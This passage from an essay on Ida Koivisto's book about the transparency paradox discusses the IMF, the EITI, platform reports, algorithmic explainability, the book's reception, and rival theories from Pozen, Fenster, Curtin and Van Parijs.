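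She suspects that the Fund can manage its image by switching between two roles, emphasising confidentiality as an adviser and disclosure as a watchdog. This is plausible, but confidentiality also had a practical purpose. About 60 percent of the Fund's mission chiefs, who lead its country teams, believed that national authorities were reluctant to raise some topics because the Fund might use what they said against them when setting loan conditions. If officials also expect publication, they may become even more guarded and tell the Fund less.

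The case also suggests that the democratic rationality has some place in global governance. In October 1998, the US Congress made $18 billion for the IMF conditional on the IMF reforming its disclosure policy. The World Bank opened up faster than the IMF, partly because its donors replenish its funds regularly, which gave campaigners repeated chances to press Congress. American voters thus had some indirect influence, but citizens of a small borrowing country had much less, and Koivisto's argument applies most strongly to them.

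### When transparency becomes its own justification

Koivisto uses "discursification" to mean the spread of transparency from legal practice into general talk, where it becomes a value in itself. The IMF's use of the word shows how loose it can become. The Fund's founding treaty obliges members to supply economic data but doesn't call this transparency. The Fund applied the word mostly to voluntary codes, publication policies and clear communication. Koivisto also describes a "transparency of transparency", where a published report can still fail to be transparent because its language is too vague.

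Another of Koivisto's examples is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), a global standard for managing oil, gas and mineral resources. When she wrote in 2021, 52 countries were implementing it, each with the support of a coalition of government, companies and civil society. The initiative is neither clearly public nor clearly private, and its members accept transparency by choice. In Koivisto's view, transparency here works by persuasion and lets participants display their virtue. She sees a wider risk that people will end up demanding transparency for its own sake.

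But the initiative's declared purpose is "open and accountable management", which makes transparency a means to something else. Whether it has become an end in itself depends on what people can do with the information. If a country's citizens learn what a mining company paid their government and can then challenge a minister about missing money, transparency still serves its older democratic purpose. If they can't, Koivisto's description fits better.

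In *The Digital Rear Window*, Koivisto compares the spread of transparency to that of a meme, in Richard Dawkins's original sense of an idea that spreads by imitation. An organisation may adopt a transparency policy because others have one, but critics can still hold it to that policy. The IMF had promoted transparency so energetically that critics could accuse it of hypocrisy, and those accusations were part of the pressure that led it to actually publish information.

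Transparency has returned to legislation as a standard separate from the right to documents. Koivisto's examples are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, which was still a proposal when she discussed it in 2021. The AI Act became law in 2024 and has applied in stages since February 2025. Koivisto observes that such a standard lets people ask whether a mechanism meant to provide transparency really does so.

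### Company reports and opened boxes

The book extends discursification to technology companies and their transparency reports. The companies choose what to count in these reports, typically government requests for user data and content they have removed. Suppose a platform reports that it removed ten million posts last year. The figure may be correct, but readers can't tell from it how many harmful posts stayed up or how many harmless ones were removed.

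She also notes that the relation between a consumer and a multinational company can resemble the exercise of public power more than a bargain between equals. Facebook, for example, set up what she calls a "court" for disputes. Platforms in the EU now have a legal duty to be transparent. *Mediated transparency*, a chapter on the EU's Digital Services Act, describes transparency as central to the act's approach to content moderation and examines how the act may legitimise the power of platforms. A legal duty makes it harder for a company to stop reporting when the numbers look bad, although someone still has to choose the reporting categories.

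Algorithms raise the further problem of the "black box", where people don't know how a system turns inputs into outputs. In her 2020 working paper, *Thinking inside the box*, Koivisto observes that most AI ethics codes call for transparency in the hope that it will solve this problem and so legitimise automated decisions. She argues that transparency can't do this because it is inherently performative, which conflicts with the unmediated visibility people expect from it.

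I don't think Koivisto's conclusion follows for every use of transparency. An auditor could give a hiring system thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the results. The test would give a mediated picture, since the auditor designed it, but it could still reveal discrimination. Her argument is stronger against the hope that opening a system will by itself make people accept its decisions.

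Koivisto also has more practical reasons for doubt that don't depend on performativity. In the FCAI interview, she mentions trade secrets, technical obstacles and the limits of human understanding. Most people can't read computer code, and even an expert who reads the code of a machine-learning system may not learn why it rejected a particular applicant, because much of its behaviour comes from patterns in the training data. If past employers favoured men, the system can learn to do the same even if no line of code mentions sex.

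Somebody therefore has to explain the system, and policymakers increasingly speak of "explainability" or "intelligibility" alongside transparency. Koivisto thinks this reverses transparency's original promise, because the message is now "do not believe what you see, let me explain instead".

This reverses the window metaphor, but hardly the public law rationality. If an automated system had refused the father's benefit, he would probably want to know which rule and which facts led to the refusal, and how to appeal, rather than see the code. The journalist would need other information, such as error rates for different groups of applicants. In both cases the explanation could be convincing but wrong, so somebody independent has to be able to test it against the system. Koivisto says it is unclear who or what is managing impressions when a machine decides. Unlike the machine, the authority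 that bought it has a reputation to protect.

### Mediated twice

In Koivisto's 2021 essay, digital transparency involves two layers of mediation. People first select what the public will see, as in any transparency practice, and algorithms then select again. For instance, a ministry's staff decide whom to count as unemployed before the ministry publishes its unemployment statistics. A search engine or social media feed then influences which citizens see the figures and what appears beside them. Koivisto compares such algorithms to newspaper editors, but readers who know that a newspaper has an editor may not notice that an algorithm has left something out.

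The second layer can also differ from person to person. Companies collect traces of what users do online ("digital footprints") and use them to tailor what each user sees, while users can present edited versions of themselves ("digital masks") to their friends. The book relates these footprints and masks to Goffman's backstage and front stage. Koivisto fears that people who live in separate "bubbles" will lose the shared understanding of reality that democratic discussion requires. She cites a 2019 canvass that recorded experts' expectations but did not measure the effects of bubbles. Of the 979 technology experts canvassed, 49 percent expected technology mostly to weaken democracy over the following decade and 33 percent expected it mostly to strengthen democracy.

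Koivisto then turns to the French theorist Jean Baudrillard and his idea of the simulacrum, a copy without an original. A representation stands for something that exists apart from it, as a table of spending stands for actual payments. A simulation has nothing behind it, but people may take it for reality, a condition called "hyperreality". Koivisto's clearest example is the deepfake video, which looks true and could be true but isn't. She suggests that it may become impossible to distinguish representations from simulacra. The book's chapter on the subject presents the move "From Representation to Simulation" as a question.

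Twofold mediation does not show that this move has happened. Two citizens may see different selections from the ministry's figures, but the figures still exist, and so do the unemployed people. A fabricated video of a minister accepting a bribe is different because it shows an event that never happened. Koivisto herself sets a limit to hyperreality with the example of COVID-19, which she was living through in Toronto as she wrote. People knew the invisible virus mostly through screens, yet it infected them regardless of how well anyone represented it.

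Koivisto warns in the FCAI interview that statistical predictions may become self-fulfilling when authorities use them in law. A court that treats a defendant as likely to reoffend may impose a longer sentence, which may cost the defendant a job and a home and so make another offence more likely. The prediction would look accurate in the records, even though it had helped cause the offence.

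## The book's reception and competing accounts of transparency

The University of Helsinki launched the book on 12 December 2022. The university's *Book launch* (2022) lists three commentators, Robert Howse, who teaches international law at New York University, Jane Reichel, a professor of administrative law at Stockholm University, and Deirdre Curtin of the European University Institute. No journal review of the book seems to have appeared since. Even *Lakimies*, the law journal that published Koivisto's 2021 article, carried no review in the year after the launch, according to the index in Suomalainen Lakimiesyhdistys' *Lakimies 2023* (2023).

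In November 2025, the book won the K. G. Idman prize of €12,500. Suomalainen Lakimiesyhdistys, the Finnish legal society that administers the prize, awards it every third year for the best Nordic research in international law, a category that includes European and comparative law. The 2025 round covered work published from 2022 to 2024. The society's notice, *Suomalaisen Lakimiesyhdistyksen tutkimusrahastosta ja Ministeri, molempien oikeuksien tohtori K. G. Idmanin rahastosta* (2025), names the book but gives no reasons for the choice. The award shows esteem for the book, but how other scholars use its argument is a better guide to what they think of it.

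Curtin is one of those scholars. In *Reclaiming transparency*, an article on the EU's AI Act, she and her co-authors Madalina Busuioc and Marco Almada draw on Koivisto's idea that transparency is a medium people look through without noticing it, but they still defend disclosure. They argue that the act reinforces secrecy requirements that stifle accountability in practice, and that disclosure is necessary, though not sufficient, for holding the makers and users of AI systems to account.

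A 2022 chapter by Alloa and a 2012 article by Ethan Bernstein are also titled "The Transparency Paradox." Bernstein, who studies organisations, describes a mobile phone factory in China where workers under observation hid what they were doing from their managers, and where giving them some privacy could improve their performance. His paradox concerns productivity rather than legitimacy, but he starts from a point Koivisto also stresses, that people who know they are visible manage what others see.

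### From the theory to European government

Koivisto continued this work in *(In)visible European government*, the 2024 volume she edited with Maarten Hillebrandt and Päivi Leino-Sandberg. Its chapters cover research methods, theory and the practice of EU institutions. Alloa and Birchall, on whom Koivisto had relied for her account of transparency as a medium, contributed to the theoretical part.

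Koivisto's own chapter, "The Human Face of Legal Transparency? Performance in Action", returns to impression management. Another contributor, Dorota Mokrosinska, argues that the usual moral arguments for transparency also support some government secrecy, and she agrees with Koivisto about how leaks affect public confidence.

Some of the empirical chapters bear more directly on the book's argument than the theoretical ones do. Stéphanie Novak examines the risk that broad disclosure rules discourage people in EU institutions from keeping full written records. Donaldson and Kingsbury had warned of the same thing in international organisations. If this happens to any significant extent, it complicates Koivisto's thesis. Her trade-off assumes that a fuller record exists behind the official one, but an institution that stops writing things down has less truth to filter or leak.

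Milka Sormunen and Davide Gnes requested documents about the EU's readmission policy, which concerns the return of migrants to other countries. They found that requests can uncover secretive practices even when the authorities refuse to release anything. A refusal may confirm that a document exists, which in Pozen's terms turns a deep secret into a shallow one, and the ground for refusing may hint at what the document contains. Koivisto's division between controlled and uncontrolled transparency has no obvious place for such a case, because the authority still controls the document but not everything the public learns.

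Other contributors found more ordinary problems. Alexander Hoppe studied information about trilogues, the negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of EU laws, and Melanie Fink and Hillebrandt studied access to documents at the border agency Frontex. They report that the information that reaches the public is often poor in quality or hard to obtain or act on. The published material would look much the same whether an institution preferred it that way or just had a bad filing system.

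Marta Maroni comes closest to the thesis of the 2022 book. In *Mediated transparency*, she argues that the transparency measures in the Digital Services Act do more to legitimise large platforms than to challenge their power, since users and regulators may still know far less than the platforms do. She analyses the measures themselves, and evidence about users would be needed to establish whether the measures make them more willing to accept the platforms.

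Curtin's epilogue is titled *Epilogue : against transparency complacency* in the version held by the European University Institute. That title fits the content better than the one Routledge lists, "Against transparency. For engaged publics", which suggests an attack on the ideal. Curtin (2023) complains that the EU's regulation on public access to documents has not been amended for more than twenty years, has no digital component and depends too heavily on people who complain. She puts her hopes in journalists, members of parliament, campaigning organisations and academics, who request documents, sometimes receive leaked ones, challenge refusals, and take cases to the European Ombudsman or the courts.

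Unlike Koivisto, Curtin emphasizes publics that know what to ask for and ask again when an institution refuses. They rarely get a clear view of anything, whereas the citizen in the window metaphor looks alone and understands immediately. A filtered document is less dangerous to these publics than to a casual reader, because they can compare it with other documents and notice what is missing.

The 2024 volume, unlike the 2022 book, has received several reviews. In the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* (2024), Rita Guerreiro Teixeira praised Hillebrandt and colleagues for examining the foundations of transparency when most writers treat it as an unquestionable virtue. Her one real reservation was that the reader has to move between studies of how access laws work and philosophical essays on democracy, though she thought a common critical agenda held them together. Evelien Brouwer,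 in *European Public Law* (2025), found the volume refreshing because it forces readers to rethink what transparency is for. Luca Knuth and Eugène Loos also recommended it. Routledge quotes all four reviewers on its page for the volume, though publishers naturally choose favourable quotations.

### Does transparency have a single logic?

Koivisto looks for a logic that transparency follows wherever people invoke it, but David Pozen doubts that there is one. In *Seeing Transparency More Clearly* (2020), he argues that transparency is not a coherent ideal in itself and has no simple relationship to the goals of government, so scholars should study particular policies in their legal, institutional and political settings.

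His earlier history of American open-government law, *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018), illustrates the point by showing how the purpose of transparency nearly reversed. The first advocates of open-government law were mostly progressives who wanted a stronger and fairer state that people would trust. By the twenty-first century, the dominant argument for transparency in American policy debates was that it would check administrative abuse, widen private choice and reduce the need for other regulation.

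Pozen would presumably agree with Koivisto that transparency is not good in itself and that its vagueness helps it to spread, but he would have reason to reject her trade-off between truth and legitimacy as a general law. If transparency has no simple relationship to any goal of government, it has none to truth or legitimacy either, and one would have to examine each case to find out whether the two conflict. The cases Koivisto studied tend to support him. Finnish access law and the IMF's publication policy put different people in control of what is released, and the word "controlled" describes both only loosely.

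But Koivisto can reply that the drift Pozen describes still needs an explanation. Progressives and opponents of regulation wanted different things from government, yet both found the same word persuasive. A theory of the metaphor might explain why, which a study of one statute will not, because both groups could believe that the facts would support their side once everyone could see them. Pozen's criticism therefore counts more against the trade-off than against Koivisto's account of why the ideal appeals to people.

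Porumbescu, Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2022), in *Government Transparency*, also think that context determines whether transparency works. They distinguish the institutional setting (the macro level), the organisation (meso) and individual behaviour (micro), and argue that the outcome depends on how these interact. If a hospital publishes its waiting times, for example, the effect may depend on whether the country has a press that will report the figures, whether managers respond by treating patients sooner or by reclassifying them, and whether readers already trusted the hospital.

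In an earlier experiment, published in 2013 as *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and two colleagues ran similar tests in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, but the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The researchers attributed the difference to national culture, though a comparison of only two countries leaves other explanations possible.

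These researchers would probably accept Koivisto's claim that openness does not automatically bring approval. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, in *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, likewise call the idea of a straightforward positive correlation naïve. But they would probably resist the step from "not automatically" to a built-in conflict. An effect that is weak in one country and strong in another suggests several causes, of which the wish to look good is only one.

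Porumbescu and colleagues also say transparency has been relatively successful against corruption, a benefit the trade-off leaves out. If a mayor stops giving contracts to relatives because the contracts are now public, residents are better off even if they discover no scandal and their opinion of the mayor doesn't improve. Koivisto discusses prevention as part of the democratic rationality, but her thesis concerns only what people find out and whether they approve.

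### How much can an institution control?

Mark Fenster, an American legal scholar, is in many ways Koivisto's closest ally. The first part of her book has the same title as his 2006 article "The Opacity of Transparency". In *Transparency in search of a theory*, Fenster starts from the disappointment that governments never release enough information, and that what they do release often fails to produce a truer democracy, better policies or a more contented public. He concludes that the theory behind transparency is wrong because it relies on too simple a model of communication, in which the state is a sender, information is a message and the public is a receiver who will understand the message and act on it.

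Each part of that picture can fail. The state consists of thousands of offices, and officials in some don't know what the others hold, so it doesn't act as a single sender. A message may be forty boxes of correspondence with the important letter unmarked. The public includes people who never look and people who read the same letter but disagree about what it proves.

Disappointment alone does not prove the theory wrong, since a campaigner for open government could say that no state has tried full disclosure yet. Fenster has to answer that more disclosure would meet the same obstacles, and the forty boxes suggest that it often would. Koivisto similarly remarked in her prize speech that if transparency were easy, people would hardly need to talk about it as much as they do. She also suggested that faith in transparency survives its disappointments because, in an age of alternative facts and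 artificial intelligence, people cling to it as a last fortress of the belief that one can see reality as it is.

Koivisto and Fenster disagree about how much control institutions have over information. Koivisto's trade-off depends on an institution being able to shape its appearance well enough to win acceptance. Fenster doubts that states have such command of their information. The subtitle of his 2017 book, *The Transparency Fix*, refers to "uncontrollable government information", and he thinks perfect secrecy is about as improbable as perfect visibility. He would presumably say that Koivisto rejects the simple theory of communication when she discusses the public but keeps some of it when she discusses the state, because her ministry sends out a flattering message and the public receives it as the ministry intended.

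Fenster's doubts apply to leaks as well. In a 2012 article on WikiLeaks, he argued that the effects of its disclosures were far less certain than either its admirers or the American government had assumed. A leak may ruin an institution's reputation, or it may have little effect because few people read it. On this view, institutions may not gain acceptance by controlling what they disclose, or lose it when that control fails. Koivisto could accept this and still make the weaker claim that institutions try to win acceptance through control. That claim would explain why they edit their reports, but it would no longer predict that the editing works.

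### Can a performance do good?

Koivisto treats performance mainly as something that comes between the public and the truth. Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian political philosopher who defends transparency, has used an idea from the Norwegian theorist Jon Elster which suggests that performance can also improve conduct. Elster called it "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". People who argue in public have to appeal to the common good, whatever their private motives, and doing so makes it harder for them to act purely in their own interest.

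Suppose a minister wants a new hospital in her own constituency to help her keep her seat. She cannot give that reason in parliament, so she argues that patients there travel too far. An opponent produces figures showing that patients in another region travel further. The minister must now support the other site, find a better argument, or look like a hypocrite. The hospital may therefore go where patients need it, even though nobody has learned her real motive.

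To the extent that a defence of transparency rests on this idea, Van Parijs could accept most of what Koivisto says about performativity, including that the debate is staged and that the speeches conceal the speakers' motives. He would reject the suggestion that this counts against transparency, because the staging improves the decision. He could also deny that gaining legitimacy here means sacrificing truth, at least where legitimacy means that citizens have good reason to accept the outcome. Their reason is that the decision survived public argument, which they can check without knowing the minister's private hopes.

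Koivisto's example of a parliament that debates what the party leaders have already settled shows the mechanism's main limit. If the minister and her opponents agreed on the site over dinner, the opponents will not produce the figures, the speeches will bind nobody, and the public debate will not affect the decision. Even a real debate may reward the minister who is better at finding public-spirited arguments for what she wanted anyway. How much good the performance does depends on whether somebody in the room has both the information and the motive to hold her to her words.
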